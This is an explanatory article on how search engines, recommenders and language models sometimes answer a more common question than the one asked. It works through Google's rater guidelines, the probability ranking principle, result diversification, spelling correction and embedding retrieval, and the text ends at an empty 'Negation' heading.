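# Artificial stupidity: when search and recommendation systems substitute popular answers for the specific question asked

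## What a user asks and what a system answers

Search engines, recommender systems and language models all respond to some sign of what a person wants. Sometimes they answer a more common request instead, as when a person describes an unusual case and gets the answer to the usual one. Researchers have no settled name for this fault. "Artificial stupidity" is an informal label that also covers several other things. "Substitution" is a plainer term for answering a more common question instead of the one the user asked.

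Suppose a person in Centralia, Washington, searches for "lewis county non emergency number" and gets an emergency number. The query comes from Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the manual for the contract raters who score its search results. Google tells raters that looking for an emergency number is not even a reasonable minor interpretation of this query, and warns that users "can become frustrated when results ignore important words". The example is for teaching and isn't evidence that Google Search ever made this mistake. The correct number is on the county's website, where *Things To Remember When Calling 911* lists 360-740-1105 for matters such as a stolen bicycle or a noise complaint, and 911 for emergencies that need immediate action.

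A query is whatever the user types or says to a system, including a full question to a chatbot. The intent is what the user wants to find out or do. An interpretation is one possible meaning of the query. For example, "apple" may refer to the computer company or the fruit. Google calls the meaning that most users have in mind the dominant interpretation, and its raters use a scale from common to rare interpretations. A system can get the interpretation right and still miss the intent. Someone who searches "is egg salad healthy" is asking about health, even if they may want to cook later, and Google tells raters that recipes with no nutritional information are not a reasonable response.

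Distinguishing words are the words that separate a specific question from a more common one. In the Lewis County query, the distinguishing word is "non". Many other differences in wording don't change what the user is asking. Google's *Automatically generating and ranking results*, the company's public account of its search engine, gives the example of "change laptop brightness" and "adjust laptop brightness", which are the same request. A good system has to ignore the swap of "change" for "adjust" but take account of "non", and it can't tell which words matter from their length or appearance.

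Head queries are the few that people type very often, and tail queries are the many that people type rarely or only once. Google reports that 15 percent of the searches it sees each day are new. A new query can still express a common need in unusual words, so rare wording alone does not make a request unusual. Substitution concerns requests that are unusual in substance, though these probably tend to have rare wording too.

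### How each system produces its output

A search engine keeps an index of web pages it has collected. When it receives a query, it corrects the spelling, adds synonyms and uses language models to estimate the intent. It then looks for matching pages, in the simplest case pages containing the same words, and ranks them. Google considers relevance, quality and ease of use, along with the user's location and settings, and weights these factors differently for different kinds of query. It estimates relevance partly with machine-learned systems that use aggregated records of how people interacted with earlier results.

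Google also uses human judgement to evaluate search results. *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (Rijo, 2026) describes a workforce of about 16,000 raters, a figure Google published in 2023. A rater sees a query and a result and scores how well the result serves the person searching. Google pools the scores to judge proposed changes to search, and no single score moves a page up or down. It often shows raters the results with and without a change, and it ran 124,942 of these side-by-side comparisons in 2023. Court records have since shown that the ratings are also used as training data.

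A recommender, such as the system that fills a video feed or a shop's row of suggestions, often works without a typed query. It picks hundreds or thousands of candidates from a large catalogue, predicts how likely the user is to click, watch or buy each one, and sorts them by that prediction, usually with a few rules for variety. It is trained on records of which items users chose, finished, skipped or returned to. If the user states a wish through a search term, a genre setting or a "not interested" button, the system uses it as one input alongside records of past behavior.

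A language model splits the query into short pieces of text called tokens and computes a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers first train the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text, then train it further on sample answers, people's preferences between answers, and tasks whose solutions a computer can check. Many models also generate intermediate reasoning or search the web before they answer. Substitution here means continuing the text as if the user had asked a more familiar question. Researchers test for it with slightly altered riddles.

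Commercial products mix these designs. AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with Google's search results, combine a language model with the company's web ranking. According to Google's *AI Overviews*, a company post from May 2024, their errors usually come from a misread query, a misread nuance on a web page, or a shortage of good pages on the subject. The word "non" could therefore be lost while the system is finding pages or writing the summary, and the user would see the same wrong number either way.

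All of these systems learn largely from records in which common requests outnumber rare ones, so some lean toward common answers is expected. This lean is often useful, and it does not by itself show whether the designers chose a bad target (a "proxy objective" in AI alignment research), the system cannot tell two questions apart, or someone decided that serving most users well was worth failing a few.

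### Bad answers of other kinds

Many bad answers are factual errors, spam, empty results or refusals rather than substitutions. In one of Google's training cases, the system answers the right question, "air canada phone number", with a wrong number. The manual's spam example, for "how to quit smoking", is a page of gibberish that answers nobody's question and wanders into how to make a cigarette symbol on a keyboard. The link for "boys pink snow shoes" gives an empty result, a reputable shop's error page with a search box and some search tips but nothing about the shoes. In a refusal, the system withholds an answer it could have attempted. Google comes close to this by aiming not to show AI Overviews on hard news topics, though users still get the ordinary links.

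A substituted answer may be accurate and well sourced but about something else, so users may not notice that their question is still open, as they would with an empty page or a refusal. In one of Google's examples for its search raters, the query "how many octaves on a guitar" brings up a box with the number of octaves on a piano and a link to a good page about pianos. Raters should give the page a fairly high mark for quality but give the result the lowest mark for meeting the user's need. In another case, someone in Paris, Texas, asks for the weather in "paris, texas" and gets the weather in Paris, France.

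Substitution also requires the system to answer a more common question than the one asked, and two of the examples don't clearly meet that condition. A query for the 2008 Australian Open men's singles result returns a page about the 2004 tournament, but there is no obvious reason to think that more people ask about 2004. For "can penguins climb", the manual shows a result about climbing a rock formation called The Penguins, which very few people want. Even the guitar example depends on a guess, though a good one, that people ask about piano octaves more often, because Google gives no query counts with its examples.

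### Changing only the distinguishing words

The definitions suggest testing a system with a matched pair, two questions that differ only in their distinguishing words, to see whether the answer changes as it should. For "lewis county emergency number" and "lewis county non emergency number", the answers should be 911 and 360-740-1105. If the system shows 911 both times, it has dropped the "non" at some stage. A wrong number for the second query alone would be weaker evidence, since a system can get a phone number wrong for many reasons, as the Air Canada case shows.

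The same answer can be correct for both queries, though. Lewis County prints both numbers on one page, so a search engine that ranks that page first for both queries has helped both users. A tester has to decide beforehand what counts as the answer. For a list of links, it is the page and what a person can read there, while for an answer box or a chatbot's reply, it is the number itself. Scoring a reply still takes some judgement. The county tells anyone who is unsure whether a situation is an emergency to dial 911, so a careful reply to the non-emergency query might mention both numbers. A script that only searched the reply for "911" would mark it as a failure.

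A changed answer can also be wrong. Several American states have a Lewis County, and a system that switches from 911 to the non-emergency line for Lewis County, New York, has given the right kind of number for the wrong place if the user is in a different one. The change may also be due to chance, because systems built on language models can answer the same query differently from one attempt to the next. *AI Overview jokes* (2025), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, describes several attempts at the query "elements that end in um but not ium". The AI Overview gave aluminum as the only such element in one attempt, though platinum and tantalum also qualify, and seemed to find none in another. The remedy is to ask each question of a pair many times, and to count a difference between the two only if it is larger than the variation among answers to the same question.

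The test also doesn't identify the cause of a failure. A system could fail on the Lewis County pair because its training rewarded the popular answer, because it handles negation poorly, or because its index has no page that lists the second number.

### What "artificial stupidity" has meant

Stephen Wolfram used the phrase "artificial stupidity" about three years after the 2009 launch of Wolfram|Alpha, his website that computes answers from its own store of knowledge. The site had just begun to give complete, successful responses to more than 90 percent of queries, and Wolfram marked the occasion with a collection of its past mistakes. It had once answered the query "guinea pigs" with the number of pigs in the country of Guinea, which was 86,431 according to a 2008 count. A note at the top said that the site was interpreting "guinea" as a country and offered the animal as an alternative.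 This reverses the usual substitution, because the user almost certainly wanted the dominant interpretation and got an obscure one.

For "what is a plum" the site returned a crater on the moon. At the time it had no entry for the fruit, but it did have data on a crater named Plum. The software registered the word "a", which should have ruled out a proper name, but apparently dismissed it as noise because the crater was the only match. Wolfram attributes most of these blunders to gaps in the system's knowledge and a preference for giving some result over none. He proposes adding more knowledge. On that account, artificial stupidity is mostly a lack of ability and partly the result of a questionable design choice.

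In one of Wolfram's examples, by contrast, the site treated "clever population" as a request for the population of Clever, a small city in Missouri. Most people would find that interpretation absurd, but it is probably what the user meant. Readers therefore can't safely assume that an answer is wrong because it seems stupid.

Programmers have also used "artificial stupidity" for AI that they deliberately weaken, such as a chess program that sometimes lets beginners win, or a chatbot that makes typing errors to pass for a person. Lieber, Mailly and colleagues (2024) seriously ask how to design an artificially stupid system. They start from a description by the French comedian François Rollin, a co-author, who had said that such a system gives wrong answers to any task. They consider this at least partly false, and the design less trivial than it seems. That seems right, because a program that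 gets every yes-or-no question wrong must have the right answers in some form.

More recent discussion of stupid AI centres on screenshots of answers that recommend glue on pizza or one small rock a day, or count two Rs in "strawberry". *Gluing Pizza, Eating Rocks, and Counting Rs in Strawberry* (Sarkar, 2025) argues that such answers are in a sense correct. Sarkar says that people who ask how many rocks to eat already know the answer and want something to laugh at and share, so a sensible reply would disappoint them. He distinguishes superficial correctness from "discursive" correctness, which is an answer's value as material for discussion. Once enough people repeat a query for fun, he argues, it no longer expresses a need for information. Google's account supports him on the facts, at least for the rocks. It said that "practically no one" had asked that question before the screenshots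 spread. The company also found many fake screenshots, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant.

Sarkar's argument applies better to the rock answer than to the Lewis County one. He has in mind blatant absurdities that everyone in on the joke can recognise, and he grants that subtler errors may mislead people who really want to know. The Lewis County answer, a plausible phone number for the wrong service, is a subtler error, and hardly anyone would bother to share it. The rock answer addressed the question as asked but drew on satire for the reply, so it was not a substitution. Collections of funny failures may therefore overstate how often AI gives absurd answers and understate how often it answers the wrong question.

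Some anecdotes do describe real substitution. Under the Language Log post, one reader reported searching Google for "American surnames of African origin" and getting common African-American surnames such as Williams, Johnson and Smith. Another tried the same search on DuckDuckGo, a rival search engine, and saw no problem. Sixteen minutes later, someone else reported that both engines gave African-American surnames. The search is a good example of the fault, but the readers disagreed about whether DuckDuckGo had it.

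These stories can't show how often substitution happens, because people post the failures and don't record the ordinary answers. Wolfram's scrapbook held only his team's favourite blunders from about three years of use. To measure a rate, someone has to choose a set of queries before seeing the answers, then judge every answer. *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) describes such a study by Oumi, a company that sells tools for building AI models, including ones that check other models' claims. Oumi assessed AI Overviews for 1,609 queries from SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions that OpenAI built, and about 91 percent contained the correct answer. Google objected that the questions are unlike what its users type. The study also counted all kinds of wrong answers together. Some of the remaining 9 percent may be substitutions, but to find out, someone would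 have to check which ones correctly answer a more common question.

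## Why the commonest meaning is usually ranked first

The tendency to substitute popular answers follows from a rule that search researchers have long treated as the best way to order results. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (information retrieval), examined when the rule holds and when it fails. A search engine that follows the rule estimates how likely each document is to be relevant to the person who typed the query, then lists the documents from most to least likely. Most people who type "apple" mean the computer company, so pages about the company rank highest.

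### The probability ranking principle

Robertson credited the principle to another information scientist, W. S. Cooper. Van Rijsbergen's textbook chapter *Probabilistic Retrieval* gives it in full. According to the principle, a system serves its user as well as its data allow if it estimates each document's probability of relevance as accurately as it can from those data, then ranks the documents from most to least likely to be relevant.

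The proof is short if serving the user means showing as many relevant documents as possible. The expected number of relevant documents in a list is the sum of each document's chance of being relevant, so a document with a 70 percent chance adds 0.7. For a list of any length, this sum is largest when the list holds the documents with the highest chances.

The principle assumes, among other things, that a document's value doesn't depend on the other documents in the list, which Robertson saw as the major problem. Someone who has just read a shop's opening hours gains nothing from a second page with the same hours, however relevant it is. The expected number of relevant documents is still correct, because the probabilities of relevance can be added whether or not the documents are similar, but it is no longer a good measure of how much the list helps.

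The probabilities also have to be accurate. *Probabilistic Retrieval* calls this assumption "extremely troublesome" because the system does not know in advance which documents are relevant and can only improve its guesses by trial. Each document must also be either relevant or not. In *Ranking in Principle*, Robertson and Belkin (1978) considered documents that are relevant to different degrees. It is then unclear whether a page that will almost certainly help a little should rank above one with an even chance of settling the question. They concluded that neither ranking by degree nor by probability is adequate alone, and that no single principle can replace both.

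The proof covers only one query at a time, which matters for rare requests. Anyone who wants the best performance over many queries must first decide how to average across them, and the principle does not include a rule for doing so.

Cooper also produced a counterexample, which Li (2010) describes in the lecture slides *Ranking in Information Retrieval*. In it, 150 users enter the same query. Any one of documents 1 to 9 would satisfy 100 of them, and only document 10 would satisfy the other 50. Each of documents 1 to 9 has a two-thirds chance of being relevant and document 10 has a one-third chance, so the principle puts document 10 last. The 50 users then have to pass nine useless documents to reach theirs. If the engine moves document 10 to second place, they pass only one, and the other 100 users still find what they want at the top.

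### Ten slots for three interpretations

Suppose that 70 percent of the people who type a query mean A, 20 percent mean B and 10 percent mean C, and that the results page has ten slots. Suppose each result matches one meaning and is relevant to everyone who intended that meaning and to nobody else. An engine that follows the probability ranking principle fills all ten slots with results for A, because each has a 70 percent chance of being relevant. The expected number of relevant results is seven, but 70 percent of users get ten and 30 percent get none.

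An engine that gives eight slots to A and one each to B and C has a lower expected number, 0.7 × 8 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 5.9, but it leaves nobody without a relevant result. Other splits are possible, and the best one depends on what the designer counts:

| Slots for A, B and C | Expected number of relevant results | Users with at least one | Users with at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 7.0 | 70% | 70% |
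| 8, 1, 1 | 5.9 | 100% | 70% |
| 7, 2, 1 | 5.4 | 100% | 90% |
| 6, 2, 2 | 4.8 | 100% | 100% |

The best column depends on what the searcher needs. The 8-1-1 split works well for a person looking for a phone number, who needs only one good result. A person choosing a washing machine may want to compare several opinions, and one result for a minority interpretation would then be little help. The 10-0-0 page is best for someone collecting everything on A.

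The table also doesn't account for the order of the results. One common measure that does, the reciprocal rank, is 1 if the first relevant result is in first place, 1/2 if in second, 1/3 if in third, and so on. Averaged over all users, the 10-0-0 page scores 0.70. The 8-1-1 page scores 0.83 if the results for B and C are second and third, but only 0.73 if they are in the last two places.

A can keep first place in all of these good arrangements. If there is only one slot, the expected number of relevant results equals the share of users who get at least one, and both are 0.7 for A and 0.2 for B. An answer box or a spoken reply has roughly one slot and can cover a second interpretation only by mentioning it in the reply, so the choice of measure matters much less there than it does for a list of links.

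### Result diversification

Researchers use the term "result diversification" for covering several interpretations of a query. Chen and Karger (2006), in *Less is More*, arrived at a form of it by trying to show at least one relevant result. Finding the best set of ten results takes too much computation, so they used a step-by-step shortcut. The engine picks the first result according to the probability ranking principle. It picks the second assuming that the first was irrelevant, the third assuming that the first two were irrelevant, and so on.

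In the slot example, if a result about A was irrelevant to the user, they can't have meant A, which leaves a two-thirds chance that they meant B and a one-third chance that they meant C. The engine therefore shows B second and C third. The method produces variety without a separate reward for it, because a second result for A can't help a user for whom the first one failed. Chen and Karger's software had no list of interpretations, so it added the words of each chosen document to its statistical description of irrelevant documents, which pushed later choices toward different vocabulary.

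They tested the method on 249 search topics and about 528,000 documents from TREC, a long-running series of shared tests in which human assessors mark the relevant documents. Ranking by probability put at least one relevant document in the top ten for 79.1 percent of topics. The new method did so for 83.5 percent, or about eleven more topics, but the average number of relevant documents in the top ten fell from 3.3 to 2.7. They also built a ranking that aimed to make all ten results relevant. It succeeded for 8.4 percent of topics, against 2.0 percent for ranking by probability, but it found at least one relevant document for only 67.1 percent. The trade-off in the table therefore also appears with real documents, though the gain from diversifying was modest. On the 50 topics that the organisers considered difficult, the gain was two topics.

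People can also disagree about which documents are relevant to a topic. Two assessors had separately judged the documents for 50 topics. On average, ranking by probability returned something relevant for 1.28 of the two assessors, and the diversified ranking did so for 1.62.

One of Chen and Karger's cases comes close to substitution. For the topic "Controlling the Transfer of High Technology", ranking by probability put results about data transfer software and disk controllers first, and nothing in the top ten was relevant. The diversified ranking included at least one relevant result. The topic would not seem ambiguous to a human reader, but the system matched it to the wrong meaning and repeated that error down the page. Diversification can therefore help with a specific query too, by limiting the effect of the system's own mistakes. It is less clear that the disk controller results answered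 a more common question, since nobody counted how often people ask about either subject.

Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, made the shares of users explicit. They considered the query "Flash", which could mean the Adobe Flash player, the hero Flash Gordon or a village in Britain. If 60 percent of users mean the technology, a proportional scheme would give it six slots out of ten. But once the official Adobe site is at the top, another five sites about the player add little. Their objective is to maximise

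P(S|q) = Σ P(c|q) × (1 − Π (1 − V(d|q,c)))

where S is the set of results, P(c|q) is the share of users of query q who have interpretation c in mind, and V(d|q,c) is the chance that result d satisfies one of those users. The product Π runs over the results in S and gives the chance that all of them fail. One minus the product is the chance that at least one succeeds, and the sum Σ averages this over the interpretations according to their shares.

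In their worked example, 70 percent of users mean one thing by a query and 30 percent mean another. The best result for the majority satisfies half of them, the next satisfies 20 percent, and the rest satisfy at most 15 percent each. Three results for the minority each satisfy 33 percent of that group. Their algorithm fills five slots with two results for the majority and three for the minority. By the formula, that page satisfies about 63 percent of all users, compared with about 49 percent for the five best majority results.

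The same objective can also fill a page with a single interpretation. Agrawal and colleagues note that if the results for a dominant interpretation are weak, the algorithm keeps adding more of them, possibly at the expense of other interpretations. In the slot example, suppose each result satisfies only 10 percent of the people who meant that interpretation. The tenth result for A still adds more to the total than the first result for B, so all ten slots go to A. The designers of a system that shows only the common interpretation may therefore still have taken other users into account.

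Agrawal and colleagues also proposed intent-aware versions of the standard measures. An evaluator scores the page separately for each interpretation, counting results for other interpretations as bad, then averages the scores, weighting each by the share of users who mean that interpretation. The reciprocal ranks above use this method. Intent-aware measures sometimes favour the common interpretation more than the standard ones do. For example, if one result is excellent for a very rare interpretation and another is good for a common one, a standard measure favours putting the excellent result first, although the average user would prefer the good one there.

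Weighting interpretations by share does not in itself reward a page for covering more of them. Precision is the fraction of results that are relevant, and an intent-aware version of it gives 0.70 to the page with all ten results on one interpretation (10-0-0) and 0.59 to the mixed page (8-1-1). The mixed page can score higher only if the measure gives less credit for each additional result on the same interpretation.

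Agrawal and colleagues took 200 queries and asked seven paid workers per query which of three topics they associated with it. The workers disagreed on more than 70 percent of the queries. The diversified ranking scored 0.869 and a commercial search engine scored 0.860 on an intent-aware measure of the top five results that gave more weight to higher places. The gain is small, but the workers' choices were independent of the software's estimates of what users wanted. In a larger experiment with about 900 queries, the researchers used the same estimates for both ranking and scoring, and they advise treating those results with caution.

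How much variety to aim for depends on how many relevant results a user needs. Lim, Sanner and Guo (2012) analysed an older method that scores each candidate by λ times its relevance, minus (1 − λ) times its similarity to the closest result already chosen. Under simplifying assumptions such as one interpretation per document, they derived λ = n/(n + 1) for a user who needs n relevant results, regardless of the length of the page. Relevance and difference from earlier results count equally for a user who needs one result, and relevance has 90 percent of the weight for a user who needs nine.

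### How Google grades interpretations

Agrawal and colleagues needed a number for each interpretation's share of users, but Google gives its raters a scale in words. The dominant interpretation ranks highest, though some queries don't have one. Common interpretations are next, and many or some users have them in mind. Minor interpretations have fewer users and are either reasonable or unlikely. The lowest level is the "no chance" interpretation, which almost nobody has in mind.

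In the manual, the computer company is the dominant interpretation of "apple", and a city of that name is an unlikely minor one. "Mercury" has no dominant interpretation. The planet is a common interpretation, and a British aircraft from the Second World War is an unlikely minor one. An overheated pet is a "no chance" interpretation of "hot dog", even though both words fit.

Raters use the scale when they judge how well a result meets users' needs. A very helpful result for any dominant, common or reasonable minor interpretation can get Highly Meets, the second-highest rating. The manual does not require raters to lower a result's rating in proportion to how few people want it. A helpful result for an unlikely minor interpretation gets Slightly Meets, the second-lowest rating, and a result for a "no chance" interpretation gets Fails to Meet.

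The highest rating, Fully Meets, requires a query with a clear intent that all or almost all users share. The Amazon website earns it for "amazon", although the word could mean other things, according to the manual. No result can earn it for "ada", because the query may refer to the Americans with Disabilities Act, the American Dental Association or the American Diabetes Association.

Google tells raters to treat an interpretation as reasonable when in doubt. It also tells them not to rely on its own top results when they research a query, because those results may leave out some meanings, which could then look rare only because Google failed to show them. Google also tells raters that the same words can mean different things in different places and at different times. Near Austin, Texas, "verbena" may mean a restaurant or a plant, while in Flint, Michigan, it means only the plant. "George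 Bush" meant the 41st president to a person searching in 1994 and the 43rd to one searching in 2004.

Google expanded its guidance for raters on minor interpretations in January 2025 and added examples, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gain 11 New Pages* (2025). But the scale describes the results Google wants, and Google's ranking software may work differently. In a May 2026 post reproduced by Search Engine Roundtable, John Mueller of Google wrote that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking".

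Raters usually score results one at a time, which makes it hard to reward a set of results for covering several meanings. Ten very helpful pages about the computer company could each get Highly Meets for "apple", even if no result was about the fruit. Google does tell raters that queries with many meanings need a diverse set of results. According to Rijo, Pandu Nayak, then Google's vice president of search, testified in court that the company combines the ratings for each query and then combines the queries into one score from 0 to 100. If Google simply averaged the ratings for each query, covering a second meaning would not in itself raise that query's score. Nayak estimated that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower the overall score by about half a point, so losing one rare meaning of one query would barely change it.

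### When the wording outweighs the prior

A query like "apple" doesn't show which meaning the user wants, so the system has little to go on except how common each meaning is. A specific query contains more evidence. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, uses the example of an image search for "jaguar". Good results would include both the car and the animal. For "jaguar as an animal", the results should instead show different jaguars from different angles. A picture of a car would be an error, and if more people want cars, it would also substitute a popular answer for the one requested.

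Bayes' rule shows how much difference the distinguishing words should make. It starts from the prior, the share of users with each intent before the system considers those words, and then accounts for how often people with each intent type them.

Suppose 100,000 people have related needs, and 1,000 of them have a rare intent. Of those 1,000, 900 type the word that distinguishes it. If 0.5 percent of the other 99,000 people type the word by mistake, they add 495 queries, and the rare interpretation is right for about 65 percent of all queries containing the word. If 5 percent type it by mistake, they add 4,950 queries, and the rare interpretation is right for only about 15 percent.

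A system that ignores the word gives the wrong answer to 900 people at either error rate. A system that always follows it gives the wrong answer to 495 people if mistakes are rare and 4,950 if they are common. People with the common intent outnumber people with the rare one 99 to 1, so following the word produces fewer wrong answers only if people with the rare intent are more than 99 times as likely to type it. They are 180 times as likely at the lower error rate, but only 18 times as likely at the higher one. The two systems give the same number of wrong answers at an error rate of about 0.9 percent.

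Favouring the common interpretation is therefore an error only when the wording outweighs the prior, at least if the system gives a single answer and all failures are equally bad. The figures are invented, and real error rates must vary a lot from word to word. People who want an emergency number hardly ever type "non" by accident, so "non" should outweigh almost any prior in the Lewis County query. An extra letter is weaker evidence. In a training example, Google tells raters that a user who types "www.netflix.coom" clearly wants the Netflix website. That is surely right, because nearly everyone who types "coom" there meant "com".

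The prior is easy to get wrong. Most Americans already know 911 and don't need to look it up, so people who want the non-emergency line may not be rare among those who search for a county's phone number. A designer who based the prior on how often each number appears on the web would overestimate the demand for 911.

Leaving out the distinguishing word is also evidence of the common intent, because most people with the rare intent can be expected to add it. At the lower error rate, 98,605 of the 100,000 people leave the word out, and only 100 of them, about 0.1 percent, have the rare intent. The system can therefore favour the common interpretation of the plain query with more confidence.

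The best single answer depends on how bad each error would be, as well as how likely each interpretation is. *Probabilistic Retrieval* includes a decision rule for errors that are not equally bad, and describes the usual assumption that they are as "not so reasonable". If the rare interpretation has a 15 percent chance of being right, it is still the better answer when failing someone with the rare intent is more than 5.5 times as bad as failing someone with the common one. Sometimes the common intent has the higher stakes. For example, a person in danger who gets a non-emergency number is worse off than a person with a noise complaint who gets 911. Even if the rare interpretation has a 65 percent chance of being right, the common answer is better when failing those who need it is more than 1.8 times as bad as failing the others.

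A search engine that returns a list of links can largely avoid choosing between meanings. Chen and Karger's method would give the second slot even to a meaning that only 15 percent of users intend, if a suitable page exists. Leaving that meaning out fails those users without helping anyone else who needs only one good result.

### The case for the common interpretation

When a query is ambiguous, some users may have to add a word, and it seems fair to keep their number as small as possible. In the slot example, 30 percent of users would have to add one if the system assumed A, and 80 percent if it assumed B. Users also know what they want, while the system can only estimate it. If the system assumes the most common meaning of a short query, most people get their answer at once and the others can easily correct it.

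Favouring the common interpretation also protects people from their own mistakes, which may outnumber rare requests, as in the example with a 5 percent error rate. The system usually has more data about common requests too, so it is likely to serve them well. A guess at a rare intent may be wrong about both what the user wants and which page would help. An engine that covers too many interpretations wastes slots on ones nobody has in mind, and even Chen and Karger's successful method for covering several showed fewer relevant documents on average.

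One objection to ranking the most common meaning first is that it burdens the same people repeatedly. Someone with a rare disease may want the less common meaning in one medical query after another, and an average over all users would not show this. The probability ranking principle doesn't answer the objection because its proof covers one query at a time. A better answer is that such a person can describe the disease in the query, but this works only if the extra words change the results. Someone who wants the fruit can accept results about computers for "apple" as long as "apple fruit" brings up the fruit. If "apple fruit" also brings up computers, the argument for a common default no longer applies, because the user has already supplied the missing information.

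## How the words of a question are corrected, rewritten or lost

When a search for "apple fruit" brings up computers, the word "fruit" has lost its effect. Search engines change users' words deliberately because most of the changes help. They also lose words by accident when they convert text into lists of numbers that barely reflect some of the words.

### Correcting the spelling

The classic method of spelling correction, the noisy-channel model, treats the typed query as a garbled copy of what the user meant to type. The software lists the queries that a slip or two could have turned into the typed one, along with the typed query itself. It scores each candidate c by

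P(c) × P(q|c)

where P(c) is how often people mean to type c, and P(q|c) is the chance that someone who means c types q. It then uses the candidate with the highest score. This is Bayes' rule applied to typing errors, with the popularity of each query as the prior.

Suppose 1 percent of the people who mean "casual" swap two letters and type "causal", while 98 percent of those who mean "causal" type it correctly. If "casual" is 50 times as common, it scores 50 × 0.01 = 0.5 against 0.98 for "causal", and the software leaves the query unchanged. If "casual" is 200 times as common, it scores 2, and the software changes the query. The change helps about two thirds of the people who typed "causal", but replaces a word the other third typed correctly.

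The method works best on common queries. Counts of past queries include brand names and new words that no dictionary has, so "www.netflix.coom" is easy to fix. Neighbouring words also help a corrector keep many rare terms. Few people type "casual inference", so a corrector that scores whole phrases will keep "causal inference". Neighbouring words help less with a rare surname, because "Smyth dentist" and "Smith dentist" make equally good sense. The corrector can then compare only how common each name is and how often people make that typing error.

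### Adding, replacing and dropping words

Synonym expansion adds words to the query. A search for "change laptop brightness" also matches pages that say "adjust" instead of "change", which helps users whose wording differs from that of the best page. But it can return wrong results when the words are only near-synonyms. If an engine treats "vegetarian" as a synonym of "vegan", a search for a vegan cake also matches cakes made with eggs. The word "vegan" is still in the query, but it no longer excludes pages that say only "vegetarian". Engines can reduce this problem by giving the original word more weight.

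Engines can also learn rewrites from records of past searches. *Learning to Rank Query Recommendations by Semantic Similarity* (Fujita, Dupret and Baeza-Yates, 2012) describes earlier work that rewrote queries to match them with advertisements, where "automobile insurance" could safely become "automotive insurance". The paper's own system, built on the logs of a Japanese search engine, suggested related queries. One of its methods counts how often people type one query soon after another. Treating such pairs as synonyms would be dangerous, because the most frequent queries after "toyota" are "honda", "nissan" and "lexus".

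Another of their methods links two queries if people who typed them clicked on the same page. The strength of the link depends on the share of the page's clicks that came from each query, which favours the more common one. Suppose the Lewis County page gets 900 clicks from people who typed "lewis county emergency number" and 100 from people who typed the non-emergency query, and that neither group clicks on anything else. The link from the rare query to the common one then has a strength of 0.9, and the reverse link 0.1. Fujita and colleagues offered such queries as suggestions, which users can ignore. An engine that substituted them without telling the user would remove "non" from the query, and the click data would seem to support the change.

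In many current systems, a language model expands or rewrites the query. Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Under Contradiction*, warn that such models may favour the more familiar version of a claim, though they did not test query rewriting.

Query relaxation removes words from a search when too few results match all of them. This spares users an empty page, which helps when the removed word hardly mattered. But a system designed to return as many results as possible will drop whichever word excludes the most, even if that word was the whole point of the search. Suppose a shop has nothing for "boys pink snow shoes", but has 40 products that match without "pink" and three that match without "boys". The system will drop "pink", even for a user who cares most about the colour. Other systems drop the most common words first, on the theory that they carry the least information.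 This protects rare names but can remove negation, because standard lists of words to ignore often include "no" and "not".

### How a query becomes a vector

An engineer can detect spelling correction, expansion and relaxation by comparing the typed query with the one the engine ran. This comparison can miss losses in embedding retrieval, which matches texts by meaning, because a word can stay in the query but have little or no effect on the results.

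An embedding model splits a document into tokens and assigns each one a vector, which is a list of numbers. The model's layers then adjust each vector according to the surrounding tokens. The model combines the results into one vector for the whole text, for example by averaging them, and usually scales it to a length of 1. The search engine does this for every document in advance. When a query arrives, the engine turns it into a vector too, multiplies each of its numbers by the matching number in a document's vector, and adds up the products. It returns the documents with the highest sums, which are the closest to the query. In practice, it uses shortcuts to avoid checking every document.

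When a system averages the vectors of the words in a query, one word can have little effect. The queries "iPhone 13 cover with ring" and "iPhone 13 cover without ring" share four words out of five. If different words have unrelated vectors of equal length, the two averages have a similarity of 0.8, on a scale where 1 means identical. But "with" and "without" appear in similar sentences, so their vectors may be alike. If the similarity between those two words is 0.8, the similarity between the queries rises to 0.96.

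Real models can do more than take a plain average. Each token affects the others, so a model could learn to change the whole vector substantially when a query contains "without". Whether it learns this depends on training, in which developers show the model queries with the right document and several wrong ones, and adjust it until the right one scores higher. If the wrong documents are mostly about other subjects, the model can pick the right one by recognising its subject, and gains little from learning what "without" does.

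The model splits a rare name into fragments that rarely appeared together in its training data, so the vector for a question about where that person was born may represent little more than "a person's birthplace". Many other people's biographies are then about as close to the query as the right one.

A model may therefore lose a word because its training data did little to teach it to keep the word, or because a single vector cannot represent the distinction. Popularity explains only the first kind of loss. Retraining helps to distinguish the two, because if better examples restore the word while the vector stays the same size, the vector was already large enough to represent it.

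### Rare names

*Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest case of loss through training data. It introduced EntityQuestions, a set of plain questions such as "Where was Arve Furset born?", built from 24 kinds of fact in the database Wikidata, with up to 1,000 facts of each kind. The paper compared DPR, an early embedding retriever, with BM25, an older formula that scores documents by the query words they contain and gives more weight to rare words.

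On Natural Questions, a standard set of search questions on which DPR had trained, DPR found a passage with the answer in its top 20 results for 80.1 percent of questions, compared with 64.4 percent for BM25. On EntityQuestions, BM25 did better, with 72.0 percent to DPR's 49.7 percent. The gap was widest for questions about someone's child, where DPR scored 19.2 percent and BM25 scored 85.0 percent. The researchers also grouped people and things by how often Wikipedia links to them. DPR did well on the most common and much worse on rarer ones, while BM25's results depended less on rarity.

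Retraining DPR on other birthplace questions raised its score on that type from 25.4 to 73.9 percent, close to BM25's 75.3, although the training names shared no tokens with the test names. Retraining only the part that encodes questions raised the score to 45.4 percent, compared with 72.8 for retraining only the part that encodes passages. The passage vectors had been bunched together, so even a good question vector could not pick out the right one. Retraining also lowered DPR's score on Natural Questions from 80.1 to 62.8 percent.

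DPR has been superseded, but the weakness remains. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf retrievers still have blind spots for particular people and things, and that these are regular enough for a simple classifier to predict.

### Negation

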